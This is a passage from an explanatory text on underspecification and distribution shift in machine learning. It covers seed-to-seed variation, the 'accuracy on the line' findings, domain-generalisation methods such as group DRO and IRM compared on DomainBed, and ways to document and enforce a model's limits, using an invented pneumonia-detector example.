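These experiments seem to conflict with the results in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and compared each model's held-out accuracy with its accuracy on shifted data. On many datasets, a plot of the two accuracies was almost exactly a straight line, and models with better held-out scores also did better on the shifted data.

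They measured the fit with *R*², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for. A perfect fit has an *R*² of 1. Before fitting the line, they rescaled both accuracies so that small differences near 100 per cent counted for more.

| Training data | Shifted test data | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | A new collection made in much the same way | 0.997 |
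| ImageNet | A new collection made in much the same way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with random noise | 0.44 |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line rather than off it. Held-out accuracy can predict shifted accuracy well even when shifted accuracy is much lower.

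#### Different ranges of accuracy

Differences in the models each group compared explain much of the conflict. Miller and colleagues' models ranged from poor to excellent, while D'Amour and colleagues deliberately compared models with almost equal held-out scores.

Suppose shifted accuracy rises by one point for every point of held-out accuracy, plus an unrelated variation with a standard deviation of one point. If the held-out scores of a varied group of models have a standard deviation of 15 points, then

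*R*² = 15² / (15² + 1²) = 0.996.

If retrained copies of one model have held-out scores with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, then

*R*² = 0.1² / (0.1² + 1²) = 0.01.

The variation unrelated to held-out score is the same in both groups. It is negligible in a choice between a weak model and a strong one, but it accounts for almost all the differences between retrained copies. So it makes sense to prefer a model with a much better held-out score, and then to stress-test models whose scores are nearly equal.

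#### Different kinds of shift

This explanation isn't enough for every dataset. Miller and colleagues also trained models to detect breast cancer in images of tissue from several hospitals. Among models with 95 per cent accuracy on the held-out test, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 per cent. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and photograph tissue. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the link between accuracy on the held-out test and accuracy at the new hospital.

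Random seeds can't account for all this variation, because it remained large when the researchers averaged each kind of model over ten training runs. Some design differences must therefore affect performance at the new hospital but not the held-out score, like the difference between recurrent units in the kidney models.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of when the line should appear. Each input is a point in *d* dimensions, and the two classes form round clouds of points with the same spread. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary, they prove that

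Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy).

Φ⁻¹, the rescaling mentioned above, converts an accuracy into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 95 per cent becomes 1.64. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 95 per cent held-out accuracy should score about 87 per cent after the shift, and one with 80 per cent should score about 72 per cent. The approximation improves as *d* grows, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to any direction a given classifier relies on.

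The proof requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the classifier, but D'Amour and colleagues chose the shift in their random-features example to harm one particular network. In Miller and colleagues' model, the linear relationship also fails if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. *R*² was 0.93 with noise that varied in the same pattern as the photographs, and 0.44 with noise that was equally strong in every direction.

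Moving a model to a new hospital is a shift somewhere between a random one and one designed to do harm. Nobody chooses a tissue stain to make a model fail, but a change of stain will affect a model that uses colour very differently from one that uses cell shape. Good results on one shift are therefore weak evidence about another, and developers have to test models on the changes they expect in use.

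### False claims that one model is better

Random seeds can also mislead people who compare average scores. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated in 2025 that 86 per cent of medical-imaging papers on classification had more than a 5 per cent chance of wrongly claiming that one method beat another. For papers on *segmentation* (outlining an organ or tumour), the share was 53 per cent. These estimates allowed for the limited number of test patients but not for random seeds.

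Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added that effect. For segmentation, the uncertainty in the difference between models *A* and *B* becomes

SE² = (*s*_A² + *s*_B² − 2*r* *s*_A *s*_B) / *n* + δ_A² + δ_B².

Here *s* is how much a model's score varies between patients, *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores, *n* is the number of test patients, and δ is the standard deviation between seeds. Testing on more patients reduces the first term but not the last two.

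Earlier studies had found values of δ between 0.002 and 0.024, and Sanchez and colleagues used 0.01, or one percentage point. With their typical values for *s* and *r* (0.197 and 0.67), the formula gives these minimum leads for a false-claim probability of 5 per cent:

| Test patients | Ignoring seeds | Including seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.8 points | 2.5 points |
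| Unlimited | 0 | 2.3 points |

A one-point lead would therefore be unconvincing no matter how many patients the researchers tested. For classification, Sanchez and colleagues found that even a six-point lead could be doubtful with fewer than 300 test cases.

This simulation may exaggerate the problem for large test sets, because the measured values of δ came from test sets of fewer than 200 cases, where a few different answers can noticeably change the average. Sanchez and colleagues expect the variation to be smaller on larger test sets, though it may remain substantial within particular groups of patients.

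They also use "underspecification" more loosely than D'Amour and colleagues do. When a seed lowers a model's held-out score, the held-out test can detect that the model is worse, whereas the retraining experiments concern copies with the same held-out score. The simulation still helps with the second step of the protocol, because it shows how much two single models can differ before it is no longer reasonable to call them "about equally good".

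### Prostate cancer: equal scores, different reasons

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, found a similar problem in models built from decision trees, a common choice for tables of patient data. The models used 23 facts about each patient to predict whether the patient would survive ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. The researchers had data on 85,432 patients and set aside a fifth for testing.

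They examined a model by setting one fact, such as tumour stage, to the same value for every test patient, averaging the predicted chances of survival, and repeating this for each possible value. Doctors would expect survival to fall steadily as the stage rises, but the model's predictions sometimes went up, even at stages with plenty of training examples.

Five clinicians helped identify nine variables, including age and tumour stage, for which a higher value should never improve a patient's chances. The researchers trained a second model constrained to follow these rules. Both models had an AUC of 0.77, although they treated several important variables very differently. A model could therefore perform equally well on the patient data whether or not it met the clinicians' expectations.

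Vallon and colleagues tested whether more data would resolve the difference by training both kinds of model on samples of between 100 and 8,000 patients, drawing 300 samples of each size. The rules improved accuracy with 100 or 200 patients, but with more, the two kinds of model were about equally accurate. The difference between their predictions shrank as the samples grew, but then levelled off.

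The experiment shows that models with the same accuracy can behave differently. It doesn't show how much they would differ if only the random seed changed, because the samples contained different patients and the researchers deliberately gave one of the models extra rules. Some of the odd predictions may also come from errors in the records or from how the researchers selected patients.

The researchers also asked six clinicians to choose between the two models' explanations for individual patients. The clinicians were more likely to choose the model with the rules when the explanations differed more (*p* = 0.031). Each clinician judged different patients, 216 in total, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have agreed.

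### Repeated pretraining of language models

BERT is much older than the text-generating models that people mostly use now. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied five small models of the newer type, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. They trained nine new copies of each, with different seeds, to compare with the existing one. Changing the seed changed both the starting parameters and how the training text was divided into batches.

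Average accuracy was generally consistent between copies of the same size. The only outliers were two of the ten largest models, whose errors jumped suddenly during training. Tests of how the models represented grammar and meaning also gave similar results for different seeds.

But copies with similar accuracy often chose different answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

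where *p*ₒ is how often two models agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular answers, that would mean the same choice about 62 per cent of the time.

Agreement between the copies peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 training steps, then fell to 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. This disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the copies learned different rules. The models were small, and two models that don't know an answer may choose differently for trivial reasons.

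The copies also varied a great deal on tests of gender bias. Van der Wal and colleagues think this variation comes more from unreliable tests, some of which are small or contain poor questions, than from real differences in bias. The same doubt applies to the StereoSet scores of the five BERT models. The sentence-similarity result is better supported, because D'Amour and colleagues compared 20 fine-tuned copies of one BERT model and found that the main pattern in their differences followed gender stereotypes about jobs.

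### Does scale reduce the spread?

Larger models trained on more data usually do better on both held-out and shifted tests, though the evidence doesn't show that their copies also become more alike. Moving from ResNet-50 to BiT reduced the standard deviation in accuracy across copies from 2.4 to 0.8 points on pixelated images, but raised it from 0.8 to 1.9 on images with changed contrast and from 0.2 to 0.5 on ObjectNet. BiT's copies also shared one pretrained starting point, while each ResNet-50 was trained from scratch, so pretraining BiT separately for each copy might have produced a wider spread.

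van der Wal and colleagues found no clear improvement with size either. All five sizes had broadly stable accuracy, but both unstable runs were at the largest size. With ten copies per size, two bad runs aren't enough to show that larger models are less stable.

It is still unclear how much the behaviour of current language models depends on the random seed used in training. van der Wal and colleagues chose small models because of the cost of computation, and even their largest had less than half a billion parameters. They mention an earlier set of ten models with seven billion parameters each, but the checkpoints aren't public. Testing each additional seed requires another full pretraining run, so outside researchers can seldom measure its effect on large models.

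## Finding and correcting an accidental limit

A team with a small image classifier can usually train it several times. The team can use these repeated runs, together with tests at other sites, to find where the model falls short and get some evidence of why.

### A diagnosis in four steps

Suppose a team has built a pneumonia detector and wants to check it for accidental limits. It could proceed like this:

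1. Write down the intended domain, the required score and the groups to test separately. This team declares the model fit for chest X-rays of adults at any hospital, and requires 85 per cent accuracy.
2. Test the model on each group, and at hospitals that supplied none of the training data.
3. Retrain the model with several seeds. If possible, repeat the pretraining as well, because copies that start from the same pretrained network can inherit the same defect.
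4. Compare the copies' scores on each test.

If every copy fails on the same test by about the same amount, the training data are the likely cause. If copies with equal held-out scores pass or fail depending on their seed, the pipeline is underspecified. These are invented results for five copies (accuracy in per cent):

| Test | Images | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Copy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
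| Held-out | 2,000 | 91 | 91 | 90 | 91 | 90 |
| Hospital C | 400 | 89 | 88 | 89 | 88 | 89 |
| Hospital D | 400 | 88 | 71 | 86 | 64 | 79 |
| Portable X-rays | 400 | 72 | 71 | 73 | 72 | 71 |
| Patients with pacemakers | 40 | 80 | 88 | 75 | 85 | 83 |

All five copies pass at hospital C, but at hospital D their scores range from 64 to 88 per cent. With 400 images, an accuracy of about 80 per cent has a standard error of two percentage points, so chance can't explain a gap of 24 points. The pipeline is underspecified, but it can already produce a model that works at hospital D, since copies 1 and 3 pass there.

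On portable X-rays, every copy scores about 72 per cent. The team should check how many portable images its archive contains and whether most of them show ill patients. With only 40 pacemaker images, the standard error is about six points, so the team needs more of them before it can say whether the model has a limit there.

### Where the inference is unsafe

A shared failure may come from biased training data, or portable X-rays may be harder to read, in which case no model would reach 85 per cent. The team can check this by training and testing a model on portable X-rays. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for models that diagnose motor faults in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*. The best model trained only on other conditions was right 78.2 per cent of the time, but models trained on the test conditions were right 99.9 per cent of the time, so the task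 itself was not too hard.

The problem may also lie in how the hospital labels or processes its images. Zhan and colleagues point out that even a well-documented processing procedure rarely comes with a tested range of conditions. This makes it hard to tell, when a model fails at a new site, whether the processing or the model caused the failure.

A more serious problem is that training is biased towards easy cues. All five copies might learn the same easy cue even though the data support a better rule equally well. The failure would then look like a data problem when the pipeline was actually underspecified. Teney and colleagues found this in tissue images from several hospitals, which models have to classify as tumour or normal. They froze all of a trained network except its final classifier, then retrained that classifier with different seeds. Accuracy at a new hospital was 68.4 per cent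 with almost no variation. When they forced the classifiers to differ, accuracy there spread widely in both directions, and held-out accuracy did not predict it. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that the data allow only one answer.

If the team suspects a particular cue, it can remove the cue from the training images and retrain. In the two-hospital example, suppose that cropping out the scanner mark lowers held-out accuracy from 90 to 85 per cent. In that case, the mark carried information that the lungs didn't, so the wrong rule scored higher on this data. If accuracy stays at 90 per cent, a good rule could have scored just as high, but training didn't produce it. Either way, the new model should do better at other hospitals. This check works only for cues that the team can identify and remove cleanly.

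Variation between copies is easier to interpret, but it doesn't guarantee that any copy is good enough. If the scores at hospital D had ranged from 64 to 79 per cent, the pipeline would be underspecified and every copy would still fail. The team might then have to correct the data as well.

### Correcting biased data

#### Collecting from new sources

New data help most when they break the link between the cue and the label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) illustrates this with coloured digits. Networks did badly on a test set in which colour usually pointed to the wrong label. Adding a training set in which colour usually pointed to the right label left a large gap between their worst and typical accuracy, but adding one in which colour was usually misleading made the gap much smaller. This is a favourable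 case, because the second added set closely resembled the hardest test. A hospital team may not find a source that differs from its archive in the way needed to break the link.

#### Reweighting

If the archive already contains some cases that break the link, the team can give them more weight in training. It divides the images into *G* groups and minimises the average of the groups' risks, (1/*G*) × Σ*R*_g(*f*), where *R*_g(*f*) is the model's average loss on group *g*. This gives small groups as much influence as large ones.

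In the original two-hospital example, the mark was right for 90 per cent of the images and the lung sign for 85 per cent. Dividing the images by both hospital and diagnosis gives these error rates:

| Group | Images | Errors, mark rule | Errors, lung rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, ill | 450 | 0% | 15% |
| Hospital A, well | 50 | 100% | 15% |
| Hospital B, ill | 50 | 100% | 15% |
| Hospital B, well | 450 | 0% | 15% |
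| Average over images | 1,000 | 10% | 15% |
| Average over groups | | 50% | 15% |
| Worst group | | 100% | 15% |

Reweighting shifts training from favouring the mark to favouring the lung sign. But the 100 images that break the link now carry half the total weight, so a large network may memorise them instead of learning the lung sign. Reweighting also can't help with a group that is missing from the archive.

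#### Group-robust training

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over *f* the largest *R*_g(*f*) over all groups *g*.

In practice, group DRO keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high losses during training. Its results can differ from those of reweighting when some groups are harder than others. Reweighting favours a model with error rates of 5, 5, 5 and 40 per cent over one with 15 per cent in every group, because the first has a lower average, while group DRO favours the second.

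The result of group DRO depends on the choice of groups. If the team groups the images only by hospital, the mark rule has an error rate of 10 per cent at each hospital and the lung rule has 15 per cent, so group DRO produces the mark rule. It produces the lung rule only if the groups separate ill patients from well ones. The team therefore needs to know roughly which cue is causing the problem and to have labels for it.

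Memorisation is a problem here too. A network that fits every training image perfectly has no training loss in any group, so a good rule and a bad one score the same on the objective. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, who proposed group DRO for neural networks in 2019, stressed the need for regularisation, which discourages this overfitting.

#### Invariance methods

Other methods look for features that predict the label in the same way at every site. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) splits the model into a part φ that extracts features and a classifier *w* that uses them. It then solves

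minimise Σ*R*_e(*w* ∘ φ) over the sites *e*, with *w* the best possible classifier on φ at every site.

Coloured digits illustrate how this should work. Suppose colour matches the label for 90 per cent of the images at one site and 80 per cent at another, while shape matches it for 75 per cent at both. The odds that colour is right are 9 to 1 at the first site and 4 to 1 at the second, so no single classifier can give colour the best weight at both. The odds for shape are 3 to 1 at both. The condition on *w* therefore rules out colour, even though it is more accurate than shape at both sites.

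This works only if the cue's strength differs between the training sites. In the two-hospital example, each mark appears at only one hospital, so neither hospital's images contradict what a model learns about the other's mark.

A method called CORAL makes the features' averages and correlations match across sites. This removes differences between scanners, but it can also remove real information. If one hospital has many more patients with pneumonia, features that detect pneumonia should have a different average there.

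#### Retraining the last layer

If a network has learned the lung sign but gives it too little weight in its final decision, the team can freeze the other layers and refit only the last one on a small set of images in which the cue doesn't predict the label. This takes little compute, and because the last layer has relatively few parameters, it needs far fewer images than retraining the whole network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argued in 2022 that this is enough to make a model robust to spurious cues.

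The tissue experiment supports part of this argument. Keeping the network frozen, Teney and colleagues found classifiers that raised accuracy at the new hospital from 68.4 to as much as 82.5 per cent, so the network contained useful information that its original classifier had not used. But they did not use a balanced set of images to find these classifiers, so the experiment doesn't directly test last-layer retraining. Last-layer retraining also can't recover anything the network never learned. The network may have learned little about lungs if an easy cue removed the errors first, and it can't have learned the lung sign if shrinking the image erased it.

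### Do the special methods beat plain training?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested many of these methods under the same conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Their test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained models on all but one domain and tested them on the remaining one. They compared plain training, which minimises the average loss over all the training images, with eight special methods. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

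Someone also has to choose between the settings. The researchers did this in several ways, including by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains and by accuracy on images from the test domain. The second way isn't a fair test, but it shows what a method could achieve with better selection. These are some of the average accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | All collections, chosen on training domains | All collections, chosen on test domain | Coloured digits, chosen on training domains | Coloured digits, chosen on test domain |
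|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |

No method beat plain training by more than one point on average, however the researchers chose the settings. Plain training also beat the best published results on several collections, probably because the researchers used a larger network, varied the training images more and tuned the settings carefully. They leave open whether the special methods can help, since the same improvements might raise those methods' scores too.

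IRM's advantage on coloured digits, where the data matched its assumptions, depended on how models were selected. It beat plain training by almost 12 points when models were selected using the test domain. The advantage vanished when only the training domains were used, because models that relied on colour scored better on them. On the other six collections, IRM averaged 69.0 per cent against 70.7 for plain training, even with selection on the test domain.

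Group DRO was unlikely to do well on the coloured digits because DomainBed's groups are whole domains. When the test domain is the one with reversed colours, colour predicts the label well in every group the method can train on. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports accuracy on that domain alone. Plain training scored 21.1 per cent, group DRO 21.2 and IRM 21.5, while the paper's own method scored 59.9.

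#### Results from 2025 and 2026

In more recent comparisons, plain training is still usually hard to beat, though there are more exceptions. For smartphones that recognise their users' activities, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no training objective that was significantly better overall, and several that were worse. Dong and colleagues trained 7,402 networks to compare plain training with eight methods for data such as video with sound. Some of the gains were larger than their description of them as marginal suggests. On motor faults, the best method scored 78.2 per cent and plain training 69.9. On cooking videos, using pictures and sound, the figures were 64.9 and 59.8. The method that did best on those videos came last on motor faults, so a builder couldn't have known in advance which one to choose.

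*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists averages across four of DomainBed's collections: 59.8 per cent for plain training with the usual network, 52.2 for IRM and 61.9 for SAGM, a newer method. Plain training with a different network, a small vision transformer, also reached 61.9. Changing the network therefore helped as much as switching to SAGM.

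Some gains depend on how the method is tested. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average improvements of two to four points when most of the network is frozen. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole network and tested it on photographs, their method scored 95.0 per cent, level with plain training (95.1) and IRM (95.2). *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports beating plain training on all of DomainBed's real image collections, but the researchers chose the settings using data from the test domain, which builders don't have when they prepare a model for an unknown hospital.

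Combining many models improves on plain training more consistently. According to *High-Rate Mixout* (2025), averaging the predictions or parameters of several models generally outperforms plain training on these collections. That study combined 18 models at a time, so the gain requires much more training.

DomainBed may make all the methods look better than they are. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the benchmark's definition of the task doesn't address pretrained networks. If a network's pretraining data included pictures much like those in the test domain, that domain isn't really new to it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question how realistic the benchmark is, since the easiest way for a team to classify cartoons would be to collect and label some.

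A team with biased training data should compare any special method with carefully tuned ordinary training. A special method is most worth trying when the team knows which cue is misleading the model and has data that fit the method's assumptions.

### Correcting an underspecified pipeline

When several models fit the data equally well, the team needs a varied set of models and extra information to choose between them. Changing the random seed may not produce enough variety, as happened with the tissue images.

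#### Training deliberately different models

Teney and colleagues train several models at once and penalise them for relying on the same features. For each image *x*, they calculate *g*_a(*x*), a list of how fast model *a*'s output changes with each pixel. A model that relies on the scanner mark has large values around the mark, while one that relies on the lungs has large values there. The training loss is

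prediction loss + λ₁ × cos²(angle between *g*_a(*x*) and *g*_b(*x*)) + λ₂ × |*g*_a(*x*) − projection of *g*_a(*x*)|²,

averaged over the images, the models and the pairs of models. The second term is smallest when the two lists are at right angles, which means that small changes to the image affect the two models independently.

On its own, this term has a trivial solution, because each model can rely on a few isolated pixels out of the thousands in an image. The third term prevents this. The researchers first use unlabelled images to learn the directions in which real images vary, then project each list onto those directions and penalise the remainder.

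The method was tested on collages of four small pictures, showing a handwritten digit, a printed digit, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one of the pictures was enough to predict the label. In each of four tests, only one picture still matched it. Models trained in the ordinary way were almost perfect when that picture was the easiest digit and no better than guessing otherwise, averaging 62.5 per cent. When eight models were trained to differ from each other, the best model for each test averaged 76.2 per cent. Fine-tuning the models and combining the best ones raised the average to 85.4 per cent, almost equal to the 85.5 per cent from training directly on the test conditions.

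These figures hold only if someone always picks the right model, so they show that the set contains good models but not that a builder would find them. The same is true of the 82.5 per cent on tissue images, where the model that did best at one new hospital usually wasn't the best at another. The unlabelled images for the collages also included the test images, which a builder wouldn't normally have.

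A small labelled sample may be enough to choose between models. When Teney and colleagues set aside 1 per cent of the images from the new hospital, fewer than 1,000, the models' accuracy on this sample correlated at 0.999 with their accuracy on the rest. A hospital could therefore label a sample of its own images and pick the model that is most accurate on them. That model would be suited to that hospital, but not necessarily to others.

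#### Adding knowledge as a constraint

If experts know something about the right rule, builders can exclude models that break it. In their prostate-cancer study, Vallon and colleagues did this for the nine variables that clinicians had helped identify. Each constraint has the form

*f*(*x*′) ≤ *f*(*x*) whenever *x*′ differs from *x* only in having a higher value of that variable.

As it builds each decision tree, the training software can reject any split that would give patients with a more advanced tumour a better predicted chance than otherwise identical patients with a less advanced one. It can also stop later splits from reversing that order.

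The constraints ruled out implausible models without lowering accuracy. But the researchers tested accuracy on a random fifth of the same patients, so the results don't show that the constrained model would do better at another hospital. A constraint on direction also doesn't limit how strongly the model relies on each variable or how it uses unconstrained variables.

#### Choosing by stress test

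The simplest remedy is to keep the copy that does best on the stress tests. In the invented table, copy 1 has the best score at hospital D. Its true accuracy there is probably below 88 per cent, because choosing the highest score favours copies that were lucky. If five copies were equally good and made independent errors, the best of them would typically score about two points above its true accuracy on 400 images. The team should test the chosen copy again on new images. It should also rerun the other stress tests, since a copy that does well on one often does no better than average on the rest.

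A team without access to an outside hospital might hold out one of its own instead. Zaveri (2026) tested a version of this idea in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*. For each test domain, he started with 64 combinations of training settings and kept the 16 with the best ordinary validation scores. He then held out each training domain in turn and chose the combination with the highest average accuracy minus the standard deviation across domains, which rewards consistency. He fixed this rule before testing it on wildlife photographs and pictures of car interiors.

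Compared with ordinary validation, the rule raised accuracy by an average of 0.1 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.7 to +1.0. It did better on five of the 14 test domains and worse on nine. Some of the differences were much larger than the average, including a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location and a loss of 4.3 points in one car. The interval is too wide to show that the two rules are equally good. But a model that copes with the differences between the team's own hospitals may not cope with a new hospital.

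### Declaring and enforcing a limit

Some accidental limits will remain. If the team can't get enough portable X-rays, it can exclude them from the declared domain so that the limit is known.

#### Documentation

A *model card* is a short document that describes a model's intended use, data and performance on different groups. The card for the invented detector should give its score on portable X-rays, the makes of scanner used in the tests and the number of images in each group. It should also mention the 40 patients with pacemakers, because users might otherwise assume the model works for such patients.

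High-risk systems may need a *safety case*, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define as a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It consists of a claim, evidence and an argument that connects them. The claim might be that the detector reaches 85 per cent accuracy on X-rays from fixed machines. The evidence would include the results from outside hospitals, and the argument would explain why those hospitals resemble the ones that will use the detector. Lee and colleagues warn that many application owners depend on a supplier's model and cannot control its updates. An update can make the claim and the list of limits out of date.

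#### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Documentation doesn't stop a busy clinic from submitting a portable X-ray. If the hospital's records show which machine took each image, a simple rule can reject the portable ones. If they don't, the team can train a classifier to recognise portable images. Both methods work only for limits the team already knows about.

A more general detector measures how far an input is from the training data. One common version takes the network's internal features φ(*x*) and computes

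*d*² = (φ(*x*) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(*x*) − μ),

where μ is the average of the features in training and Σ describes how much they vary together. The system rejects the image if *d* exceeds a threshold. This would probably catch a hip X-ray, which differs from a chest X-ray in many ways.

A detector that examines one image at a time, without the patient's diagnosis, can miss a familiar-looking image in which the cue is misleading. In the two-hospital example, a third hospital buys the same scanner as hospital A. Its images all have the familiar mark and an ordinary pair of lungs, so none looks unusual. Only the relationship between the mark and illness has changed, and the detector can't measure that relationship.

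#### Abstention

A model can also abstain, leaving a case to a doctor when its confidence is too low. Suppose the team requires a confidence of at least 75 per cent. Two models with the same accuracy on the original images would behave very differently at the third hospital:

| Model | Share of patients answered | Confidence in those answers | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the mark and the lung sign | 50% | 98% | 85% |
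| Uses only the mark | 100% | 90% | 50% |

The first model estimates only a 61 per cent chance of illness for patients without the lung sign, so it abstains on them. This avoids many errors, although the model is still far too confident in its remaining predictions. The rise in abstentions, from 22 per cent on the original images, can also alert the team to the problem. The second model never abstains, because every image has the mark it relies on. Abstention therefore helps when a model has learned several cues that can conflict, but not when it relies completely on the wrong one.

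Making a model more accurate may not make it better at detecting its own mistakes. Dong and colleagues also tested how well their models detected unfamiliar inputs and likely errors, and found that some of the special methods made the models less trustworthy even as their accuracy rose.

### Failures nobody thought of

The team can only test for problems involving the groups, sites and cues on its list. Even the certificates that Khanzadeh and colleagues developed could fail without warning when a network used a route that none of the candidate explanations included. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make a similar point about training methods. Each method relies on something staying the same across domains, which nobody can verify for an unseen domain.

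Testing at outside hospitals partly answers this objection, because they differ in ways that nobody has to list in advance. Hospital D might use a different scanner, treat older patients and store its images in another format, and a test there covers all three differences at once. Deliberately different models can also reveal cues the team hadn't considered, though someone still has to recognise which are spurious.

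The team can continue testing after release by having doctors check a random sample of cases. If they check 300 and find no errors, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the overall error rate is below about 1 per cent. But this check may miss errors in small groups, because a random sample of 300 patients has a 74 per cent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up one patient in a thousand.
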